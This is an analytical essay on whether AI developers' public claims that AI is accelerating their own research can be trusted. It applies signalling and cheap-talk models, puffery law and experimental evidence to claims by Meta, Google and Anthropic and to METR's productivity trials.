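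Requiring developers to publish hard facts could have drawbacks. In the 2016 paper, mandatory hard disclosure reduces the amount of soft information that reaches outsiders, presumably because they can no longer learn anything from the choice to certify. Heinle and Huang, in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, add that disclosing more hard information can lead managers to favour what is measured over value that is harder to show. If outsiders judged a laboratory by audited code counts, it might write more code than its research needed.

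Greater trust can also make lying more profitable. If 90 of the 100 developers had to tell the truth, outsiders would value a good claim at 0.82 instead of 0.43, so each remaining liar would gain more. The 2012 working paper therefore predicts that frauds will be rarer but larger where trust is high.

### Do these models fit AI developers?

These models leave out penalties for lying and reputation over time, and they assume that outsiders know which way the speaker wants to mislead them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver even knows the size of the bias. This seems a lot to assume about AI developers, which have both investors and regulators to consider.

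A developer's bias probably isn't constant. Antić and Persico, in *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, study conflicts that arise from earlier choices, such as how many shares each side bought. A developer about to raise money might similarly want to exaggerate more than it did a year earlier. If its bias doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 on the scale above, only two words would remain, with the cut-off between them at a speedup of 1.6. A developer with a speedup of 1.7 would have said "significant" before and would use the top word now. Outsiders who compared the two statements would conclude that the speedup had grown, when only the developer's finances had changed.

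Outsiders who don't know a developer's bias can learn more or less from its claims than they would if they knew it. In research Chakraborty and Harbaugh review on talk about a single quantity, listeners may learn more from an expert who might be unbiased than from one with a known, moderate bias. But if a developer always wants to look either as fast as possible or as slow as possible, and outsiders don't know which, they can learn from its claims which one it wants but nothing about its speedup.

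Conflicting motives can make a public statement more informative than private ones. A developer that privately tells investors it is fast and regulators it is slow informs neither. If both hear the same statement, the two motives might balance, so that the developer would most like everybody to believe its speedup is 2, whatever the truth. It can then credibly say whether its speedup is above or below 2. Outsiders will believe 2.5 if it says above and 1.5 if it says below, and since both are equally far from 2, it has no reason to lie. It would still prefer that they learned nothing and kept believing 2.

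Bertomeu and Marinovic's advice about unfavourable news assumes that the manager always wants a higher price, so a modest report goes against her interest. An AI developer, however, may want regulators to believe that its speedup is modest, so outsiders can't simply treat a report of a modest speedup as an admission.

Whether a comparison is credible also depends on the developer's motives. "Coding is much faster, choosing research directions is not" was credible because the developer wanted to look fast at both. Another developer might want to look fast at coding, to sell its coding tools, and slow at choosing directions, to avoid frightening people about runaway AI. It would make the same claim whether or not it was true, so outsiders should ignore it. But this developer could credibly say whether its speedups were high or low overall, which the first developer could not. If it said they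 were high, outsiders would put both tasks at 2.33, and the gain from looking fast at coding would cancel the loss from looking fast at choosing directions.

Outsiders who don't know which developer they are dealing with could ask about a third task. Both developers might care equally about looking fast at coding and at running experiments, and differ only in how much they want to look fast at choosing directions. Either could then be believed when it says which of the first two tasks AI has sped up more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some informative talk is always possible when there are more subjects than possible kinds of speaker. But real motives may not come in a few known kinds. Barton (*Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, 2024) adds small random quirks, known only to the speaker, to the speaker's preferences and finds that persuasion is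 then generically impossible if those preferences are statistically independent of the listener's.

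## Why do such claims come out both inflated and vague?

The disclosure models above assume that a developer can't lie, and the cheap-talk models assume that it can lie without penalty. In practice, most lies are possible but carry some penalty. A developer that publishes a false figure may face a lawsuit or a fine, may have to doctor its records to match, and may have staff who dislike lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's model. In that version, almost every speaker exaggerates, even though listeners expect it and allow for it.

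### Inflated figures

Take the same scale as before, with speedups anywhere from 1 to 3 and every developer wanting outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Now add a penalty that grows with the square of the lie. Suppose that a lie of a given size hurts the developer half as much as an equally large gap between what outsiders believe and what it wants them to believe. (These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured what lying costs an AI company.) Kartik's formulas then give:

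| True speedup | Published claim | What outsiders believe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.69 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.88 |

The developer at 2 claims 2.2 because, at that point, the gain from a slightly higher claim equals the extra penalty. Raising the claim raises outsiders' estimate by the same amount, towards the 2.1 that the developer would like. The gain is proportional to the remaining gap of 0.1, and the extra penalty is proportional to half the size of the lie, so the two balance when the lie is 0.2. In general, away from the ends of the scale, the exaggeration is close to the bias divided by the weight of the penalty. If the penalty were half as heavy, developers would exaggerate by 0.4.

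Outsiders who know all this subtract 0.2 and arrive at the truth. But they would also subtract 0.2 from an honest claim, so a developer at 2 that published "2" would be taken to be at 1.8. The developer therefore exaggerates, even though doing so deceives nobody and does it some harm, because an honest claim would harm it more.

The pattern breaks down at the top of the scale, where developers run out of larger claims to make. In this example everyone above 2.76 claims 3, so outsiders can't tell them apart. Real speedups have no obvious maximum, and Kartik notes that in a related model with no maximum, any disincentive to lie, however small, lets listeners work out every speaker's true figure.

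Nearly all the published figures are false here, but outsiders learn far more from them than from the three truthful words in the cheap-talk example. Outsiders' typical error falls from 0.25 of a multiple to about 0.02. A penalty also keeps claims informative when developers are more biased. Without one, outsiders learned nothing once developers wanted to look half a multiple faster than they were. This penalty raises that threshold to 1.5 multiples, at which point all developers claim 3.

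Credulous listeners can restrain a speaker much as a penalty does. If there is no penalty but a third of outsiders take every figure literally, the same reasoning leads the developer at 2 to claim 2.3. It doesn't go higher because the credulous third already believe 2.3, which is more than it wants them to believe. This would not restrain a developer that wanted everyone to believe the largest possible figure.

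All of this assumes that outsiders know how much developers gain and lose by exaggerating. Outsiders who guess wrong will discount claims by the wrong amount. An unusually honest developer suffers most, because outsiders will apply the usual discount to a figure that doesn't need it.

### True but broad statements

A developer whose true speedup is 2 can avoid lying by saying that it is "somewhere between 2 and 3". Kartik assumes that such a statement carries no greater penalty than the exact truth, provided the range includes the true figure. Fully sceptical outsiders would respond as if the developer had claimed exactly 2, and so believe that the speedup is 1.8. Broad statements are therefore useful to a developer only if some outsiders are less sceptical.

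In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested whether people are that suspicious. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and decided what to tell a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders could not lie. In one version, with 80 of the 158 participants, they could name any range containing the true number. In the other, they could give the exact number or say nothing.

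Senders who could be vague usually named a range from their true number up to 5. A sender with a 3, for example, would say "3 to 5". A receiver who understood this would guess the bottom of the range. Many did, but another large group guessed the middle. On a scale where 0 is the bottom of the stated range and 1 is the top, the true numbers averaged 0.13 and the guesses 0.25, counting silence as the full range. Receivers became more suspicious as they saw the true numbers round after round, but they were still overestimating at the end.

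Senders also disclosed something more often when they could name a range (75% of the time) than when they had to be exact (51.5%). So a rule that demands exact figures would lead to more silence, which misleads the same trusting people. Deversi and colleagues calculate that receivers as a whole should still end up better informed, whatever the proportion of trusting ones. In the experiment, trusting receivers' errors fell by about a quarter of a point under exact language. The improvement across all receivers was small and could easily have been chance. It was clearer when the researchers, after seeing the data, looked only at rounds in which the sender had played the theoretically best strategy.

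People who can lie may still prefer to be vague. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, 2010) studied pairs of people who could each contribute to a joint project of low, middling or high value. Only the leader knew the value. She decided whether to contribute and sent a message, and then the follower decided whether to contribute. When the value was middling, both did well if both contributed, but a follower who knew the value would do better by keeping his money. The leader therefore had a reason to hide the value.

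When leaders had to name a single value, they lied about a middling value more than 70% of the time, mostly by calling it high. They lied much less when they could also be vague or send a blank message. The share of middling cases in which a leader contributed and falsely said "high" fell from 43% to 18%.

Leaders with a high value had no need to be vague, and about three quarters of them contributed and said exactly what the value was. A vague message was therefore a sign that the value was probably not high. Leaders who contributed sent the message "middling or high" only 15 times, and the value was high in two of those cases. But followers contributed about 71% of the time after that message, against 87% after "high", and the difference was not statistically significant. They don't seem to have noticed that leaders with a high value usually stated it exactly.

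This suggests that a vague speedup claim is weak evidence of an unimpressive speedup, since a developer with an impressive and well-measured one would have more reason to state the figure. The evidence is weak because the participants knew the true value exactly, whereas a developer may be vague because it doesn't know its own speedup. Deversi and colleagues similarly note that some organisations use vague language to convey real uncertainty, and that forcing them to be exact would leave listeners too confident.

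### Praise that nobody can check

A claim can also be so vague that it doesn't even commit the speaker to a range. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2014), in *Persuasive Puffery*, apply their earlier work on comparisons to show why sensible listeners shouldn't always ignore such a claim. Praise for one feature of a product is an implicit comparison, because the seller could have praised another feature instead.

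In their example, a product costs 10 and has two features. One is worth 3 and the other 1, but buyers don't know which is which. Half of buyers care three times as much about the first feature as the second, and the other half have the reverse preference. Without any praise, each buyer expects a value of $3\times2 + 1\times2 = 8$, 2 less than the price. Allowing for random differences in taste, the chance of a sale is about 12%.

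Now the seller praises the first feature. Buyers who care most about it expect $3\times3 + 1\times1 = 10$, and half of them buy. The rest expect 6, and about 2% of them buy. The average chance of a sale is 26%, more than double what it was. As before, the seller would gain nothing by praising the wrong feature.

Praise attracts more buyers than it drives away here because few would have bought without it. If the product cost 6, the same praise would lower the chance of a sale from 88% to 74%. By this account, developers struggling to win over investors or recruits should be the most inclined to make vague claims about self-improving AI, and a developer that most investors or recruits already prefer should be less inclined to make them.

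The effect also depends on the seller not knowing what each buyer wants. If the seller knew, it would praise whatever that buyer cared about, and buyers would learn to ignore the praise. So a public letter may be more persuasive than a private pitch.

*Puffery as Occlusion*, by Bao, Dukes and Xiao, treats puffery as pure noise that carries no information for the buyer. It finds that puffery can still work, but only on buyers who have limited attention and already lean towards the seller. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, puffery works on nearly the opposite audience. Both models could be right about different listeners, and both imply that a vague claim can be worth making even when nobody takes it at face value.

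### Puffery, opinion and fact in US law

American law treats statements differently depending on how definite they are. The least definite are puffery, vague praise that courts assume no reasonable person relies on.

The best-known example is *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2000. Pizza Hut had sued over its rival's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan by itself was puffery, but accepted that it became a misleading claim of fact once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the misleading claim affected what customers bought, but the case shows that a vague claim that is safe by itself can become risky when it appears with specific ones.

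The law partly protects statements of opinion. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and investors sued after the government accused it of taking kickbacks. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion includes a false statement of fact, or if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that make it misleading to a reasonable investor. The ruling concerned documents that companies file when they offer securities to the public.

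Suppose a company wrote in such a document, "We believe AI has doubled the pace of our research." The company would not be liable just because the true gain was 60%. It might be liable if its own study had found a gain of 10% and it didn't mention the study.

Companies have the least protection when they state facts that someone can check. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Both cases were fairly simple, because an investigator can find out whether a firm uses a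 certain kind of AI. It would be much harder to prove that a developer's true speedup was 1.4 when it had claimed 2, because the no-AI baseline is itself an estimate.

A developer's lawyers could still reasonably worry about publishing the figure of 2. If the figure came with a baseline and a method, an unhappy investor could sue, obtain the company's records and search them for a lower estimate. "Dramatically faster" gives the investor much less to base a lawsuit on. An honest developer faces this risk too, because its best estimate may turn out to be wrong and defending a lawsuit is expensive even if it wins.

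The law deters exact claims but barely deters vague ones. In Kartik's model, as the deterrents to lying disappear, speakers who always want to look better move towards the strongest claim available. This would explain why claims can be both inflated and vague. Developers have reason to avoid figures, and once they do, little stops them from using the most enthusiastic words.

### Does immunity warn listeners?

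One reply is that if everybody knows companies can't be sued over vague praise, everybody also knows to discount it. The legal distinction between vague praise and specific claims then helps listeners. A developer that states an exact figure has accepted a legal risk it could have avoided, so outsiders can reasonably give its claim more weight. On this view, the law doesn't need to punish puffery, since listeners already give it little weight.

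The reply seems right about people who know where the line is, such as securities lawyers and experienced investors, but less convincing about everybody else. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, argues that the doctrine really describes what courts ignore, though it is presented as describing what consumers ignore. Courts neither require nor allow evidence of how consumers react to puffery, so a ruling that no reasonable person would rely on a claim doesn't establish whether people do. She thinks the doctrine should instead cover claims whose truth is too hard to assess in court. A general claim of faster research could fit that description even if many people believed it.

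The limited evidence suggests that people don't discount vague claims enough. Many listeners in both experiments above gave vague messages too much credit. Outside the laboratory, *Are vague claims good for your brand?* (African Marketing Confederation, 2026) reports on a University of Missouri study of Airbnb, which found that puffery increases the seller's earnings. None of these studies involved investors with millions of dollars at stake, who presumably read more carefully. But claims about AI research also reach voters, journalists and job applicants.

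### Zuckerberg's "glimpses"

On 30 July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that over the previous few months the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable".

The claim would be false if no AI system at Meta had contributed anything to its own improvement, so it isn't pure puffery. But "improving themselves" could mean anything from a model suggesting one useful change to the code that trains it to a model designing its own successor. The letter doesn't say which systems improved, by how much or compared with what. Since a "glimpse" can be a single event, one example from Meta's records would probably be enough to make the sentence true.

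A sceptical reader should therefore assume the weakest claim in the range, that at least one of Meta's systems had helped to improve itself at least a little. This is compatible with a research speedup of almost exactly 1. Readers who assume the middle of the range, as many receivers did in the experiment, will imagine something much closer to recursive self-improvement. The word "undeniable" encourages this stronger reading, although nobody outside Meta could check the claim.

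We can't conclude that Zuckerberg was hiding a disappointing figure. He may not have had a figure at all, or Meta may have had commercial reasons to keep the details private. He also called the improvement slow, which suggests he wasn't only trying to impress. But he risked little by saying so, because "slow" has no baseline either.

A checkable version, to invent an example, might have been, "Between April and June, changes that our models proposed cut the computing power needed for training by 4%, compared with the same training code without those changes." An auditor could test that claim by running the code with and without the changes. Confirming it would still not show how much faster Meta's research was going, because the company's engineers might have found the same savings themselves.

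## What have the developers claimed, and how much of it can be checked?

Zuckerberg's letter contained no figures, but most other prominent claims from 2025 and 2026 did. Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code. Anthropic has made more detailed claims in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5, and in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. It announced on 26 October that it had filed for the sale (Anthropic, 2026).

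| Claim | Date | What it measures | Baseline | Who measured it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta has "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves | July 2025 | Unclear | None | Nobody named | Nothing |
| AI generates 75% of Google's new code | 2026 | Share | None | Google | Very little, since most of the code is private |
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged | June 2026 | Share | Low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic | Nothing directly |
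| Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code | June 2026 | Proxy for uplift | 2024, or 2021 to 2025 | Anthropic | Nothing directly |
| Claude made training code about 52 times faster | June 2026 | Skill at one task | The code before Claude's changes | Anthropic | The result, if given the code and the model |
| Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI | September 2026 | Closest to the rate at which models improve | An earlier pace | Anthropic | Overall progress in part, but not AI's contribution |
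| Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code | October 2026 | Share | None | Anthropic | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic's engineers contribute over 45 times as much code | October 2026 | Proxy for uplift | 2024 | Anthropic | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic is "continuously accelerating" its development | Amended prospectus | Research output or the rate at which models improve | None | Anthropic's stated belief | Nothing specific |

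A proxy is something countable that moves with the quantity of interest but isn't the same thing. The table leaves out Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is another share, and OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern, which is about what a system can do.

### Three shares of three different things

The shares of 75%, 80% and 90% measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as a single rising trend. Google's figure covers new code at a company that also runs a search engine and an advertising business, so much of that code presumably has nothing to do with AI research.

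Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines of code merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. According to a footnote in the essay, Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. According to the same footnote, 80% may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated automatically rather than written by a person. News reports on the essay used different figures. The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

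The prospectus then put Claude's share of "contributions" for September 2026 at more than 90%. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus doesn't say whether a contribution is a line, a single change or a set of changes. If Claude made one change of 9,000 lines and people made nine changes totaling 1,000 lines, Claude would have written 90% of the lines but made only 10% of the changes. The prospectus also doesn't say how much of Claude's code reached production without human edits. So we can't tell whether Claude's share rose between May and September or Anthropic changed how it counted.

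### From 8 times to 45 times in one quarter

The essay reports that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The prospectus gives a third-quarter average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. Research output is unlikely to have grown nearly as much, so either the measure changed or a line of code became worth much less.

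Kwa's model gives a rough idea of how much less. On the same assumptions as before, 45 times the code would mean 6.7 times the research output per person and R&D about 2.8 times as fast. But Anthropic said in its September system card that it had seen no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The code count and this statement can both be true if each line now contributes less than a third as much as it did in 2024, or if the surge was too recent to count as sustained. This is only an illustration, but it shows how little we can infer about the pace of research from a code count.

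Anthropic makes a similar point in the body of its essay, where it calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" but doesn't say how large the overstatement is. The essay's opening paragraphs give the figure without this warning. The Decoder kept the warning in its report, while The Next Web left it out and called the productivity gains "stark". So even when a developer publishes a warning with a figure, it can expect many people to see only the figure.

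A footnote in the essay gives another reason to be careful with code counts. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Anthropic mentions this to show the strain on shared infrastructure. But the world's software presumably isn't improving 14 times as fast as it did in 2025, even allowing for new users, so the amount of code can grow much more than what the code achieves.

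### What the footnotes add

The 52-fold figure is the easiest to misread, because it measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster Anthropic does research. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

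Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left, and should not be read as a real-world training speedup. It suggests instead comparing models with each other on the same task, or with a skilled person, who would need four to eight hours to reach a multiple of 4. These comparisons seem informative about Claude's ability. An outsider with the starting code, the checks and access to the models could repeat the test, so this claim is easier to verify in principle than any claim about Anthropic's private codebase.

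Another footnote changes the meaning of a result about research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

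The main text says that Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. Only the footnote gives the results for 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong and the models won about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time overall only if the researcher's next move was weak in over two thirds of cases. The upward trend on the first set may still be real, but someone who sees only the 64% win rate from that set could easily conclude that Claude already has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

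The essay's discussion of task length contains a smaller mismatch. The main text says Claude Opus 4.6 can "reliably complete" tasks of up to 12 hours, but a footnote explains that this means succeeding half the time, which few people would call reliable. The footnote adds that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability.

Anthropic put some important caveats in the main text. Beside its staff's estimates of their own uplift, it says that the true figure was probably somewhat lower. It is also fairly open about the limits of an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, and the agents closed 97%. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.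 The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people would work in an ordinary week.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus deserves more weight than an essay because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in it, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked its figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it calculates several operating metrics from internal data that no third party has verified, and the 90% figure comes from that data.

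The most direct statement about speed is in an amended version of the filing, which Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes. Anthropic writes that the computing power it gives its own staff compounds Claude's benefits, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". The sentence has no figure or baseline, and a very small gain each month would make it true.

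Anthropic also introduces its claim about speed with "we believe", while it states the code figures as facts. After *Omnicare*, the claim about speed is therefore legally safer than the code figures. But an investor who wanted to prove a code figure false would first have to establish what counts as a contribution.

The filing has other figures that seem relevant to acceleration but don't measure it. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the value of its own use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, that value has exceeded the monthly cost of the company's employees, excluding share-based pay. This measures an input to the work rather than its output. Revenue in the third quarter was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while the number of employees rose a little more than fivefold. Revenue is much easier to verify than research speed,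 but it also depends on demand for the product. Anthropic credits Claude with only part of the gain in revenue per employee.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for having each Claude help build the next, as the company's core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. If investors accept this, they have reason to care whether the acceleration is real, and a developer raising money has a strong incentive to appear to be closing the loop quickly.

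The prospectus also contains many statements that might put investors off. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI-assisted research could make models advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. A company usually has little to lose by saying that something bad could happen, so such warnings shouldn't be treated as admissions. This warning also implies that progress is fast, which may attract investors.

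A more specific passage seems more informative. As Inc. Russia describes the amended filing, Anthropic's internal assessments suggest that AI could soon sharply accelerate its progress, but the company has not found that any existing model has crossed that threshold. The filing apparently adds that staff did not recognise some jumps in models' abilities until development was complete. This is harder to dismiss as routine caution because it describes something that has already gone wrong.

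OpenAI's investors may eventually get a similar document. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026.

### Most claims about models are hard to check too

Claims about research speed could be vague because developers benefit from vagueness, or because AI companies publish hard-to-check claims about everything. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides some evidence for the second explanation. It audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. The claims were about the performance, safety and reliability of models, not about faster research.

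Chaudhury asked whether someone could validate each of the 61 claims using only the information released with it. He scored them on a rubric with six fields, all about whether another person could reproduce the result. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest may still be true, and a different rubric might have given a different percentage. The sample is also small, and he describes the audit as a proof of concept.

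The three commonest problems also affect the claims in the table:

- Ambiguous wording, as with a "contribution" that might be a line or a whole set of changes.
- Incomplete protocols, meaning that the developer doesn't describe the test fully enough for someone else to run it. The account of the 52-fold speedup, for instance, explains the task but doesn't supply the code.
- Missing access to what the developer used to make the measurement. Even a perfectly defined share of merged code would have this problem, because outsiders can't see the codebase.

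A developer could fix the first two by defining its terms and publishing its methods, without revealing much about its models. To fix the third, it would have to share private records or let someone it trusts examine them.

A larger audit with a more lenient scale found a higher proportion of well-supported claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that evaluates language models. About 38% were well supported, 20% had no substantiation, and the rest fell in between. Support was weakest for safety claims, of which 26% were well supported and 28% had no substantiation.

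If most claims about models are hard to check, the same difficulty with claims about research speed is little reason to suspect a deliberate strategy. It may reflect habit, haste or a lack of agreed standards. It could still be strategic, since developers also benefit when people think well of their models' performance and safety.

### Scores that outsiders can check are mostly accurate

Benchmark scores are a useful comparison because a developer that inflates one risks being caught. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared its results with the published scores.

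| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, and found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by asking a model each question many times and taking the majority answer.

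The test could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch's own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the test would have flagged a published score only if that score was wrong by roughly 4 to 6 points. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's, and all seven averaged 1.1 points higher. Chance could easily produce this difference, even with the seven tests pooled, but so could slightly favourable rounding or settings. Epoch also tested only one model per developer, on one benchmark.

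Mistral hadn't reported a score for Mistral Large, so the eighth score came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed. It was by far the lowest, as the unraveling argument would predict, but one model from 2024 is too little to test the theory.

The comparison shows that developers report accurately when a claim is well defined and outsiders can repeat the measurement. We can't assume that they are equally accurate about research speed, because the risk of exposure may be why they report benchmark scores accurately. A more charitable explanation is that they have staff who care about getting all their numbers right. The GPQA results fit both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to take claims that developers expected nobody to check and compare them with the underlying records.

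### Hype and vagueness?

The claims only partly fit what the earlier models and the law on puffery suggested, which was that developers would avoid exact figures and use enthusiastic words instead. Six of the nine claims in the table contain a figure, but three of those figures are shares of code, two are amounts of code per engineer and one is a score on a task. None measures research output or the rate at which models improve. Of the three claims that come closest to acceleration itself, Meta's "glimpses" and Anthropic's "continuously accelerating" are favourable and vague, while the one in the system card is a denial that a particular threshold has been reached.

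So developers give figures for what their systems record automatically, and use vaguer language for what most people want to know. The nine claims aren't a random sample, and seven come from Anthropic, so the pattern may reflect that company more than the industry.

One explanation is commercial. According to Infobae, the trade publication AI News Today commented that the 90% figure also works as an advertisement, since Anthropic sells the coding tool that presumably wrote much of the code. Figures for code can also make a vague claim nearby seem more credible. Another explanation is that code is easy to count, while there is no agreed way to measure how much faster research has become, so even an honest developer would publish exact figures for code and vague statements about research.

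Anthropic published caveats that a company interested only in looking fast would have left out. It called its own figure almost certainly too high, reported that Claude's suggestions lost 80% of the time when researchers already had a good idea, and said that Claude's code had been worse than people's as recently as late 2025. Some of this may be protection against later embarrassment, but readers can still use it to question the company's more impressive claims.

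The system card's denial would be true in very different situations, though it looks like an even clearer exception. It would be true if AI had made progress 1.9 times as fast. It would also be true if progress had tripled, with AI responsible for less than a doubling and extra compute for the rest, or if AI had doubled the pace for a few months but Anthropic did not yet regard this as sustained.

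How much to trust Anthropic's denial depends on which audience it had in mind, as with any report of a modest speedup. If Anthropic mainly wanted to look slow, a sceptical reader should assume a speedup close to 2x. We should take that possibility seriously, because the only close outside check so far concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated the speedup.

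## How accurate are researchers' own estimates of their speedup?

An AI developer could also publish a wrong figure because it doesn't know the right one. The disclosure and cheap-talk models assume that the developer knows its own speedup, but in practice it has to estimate the figure, and the easiest way is to ask its staff. The best evidence on how accurate such answers are comes from a trial in early 2025, in which METR asked programmers how much AI had sped them up and also measured the actual effect.

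### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their normal work on mature open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because they had already defined their tasks, they couldn't switch to work that suited AI or split one job into several once they were allowed AI on a task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported how long each one took. When allowed AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude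 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked only 0.84 times as fast with it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

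The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. But they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

The participants were also free to work without AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. A programmer who knew that AI was slowing her down and cared only about speed would have stopped using it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted some delay in exchange. But that doesn't explain why they believed there was no delay.

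We shouldn't use the 19% slowdown as an estimate of what AI does now, because the tools tested are far out of date and people who know a huge codebase well are unusually hard to help. The gap between people's believed and measured speedup is more relevant here, but it comes from only 16 people. METR knows of no other field experiment that has asked people about their speedup and tested the same people on the same measure.

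### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. This time the results suggested a speedup, though they didn't rule out a small slowdown. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

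METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have barred them from using AI on half their tasks. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

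Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This can make the trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save a quarter of the total time. But if the programmer holds back the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial will show no time saved.

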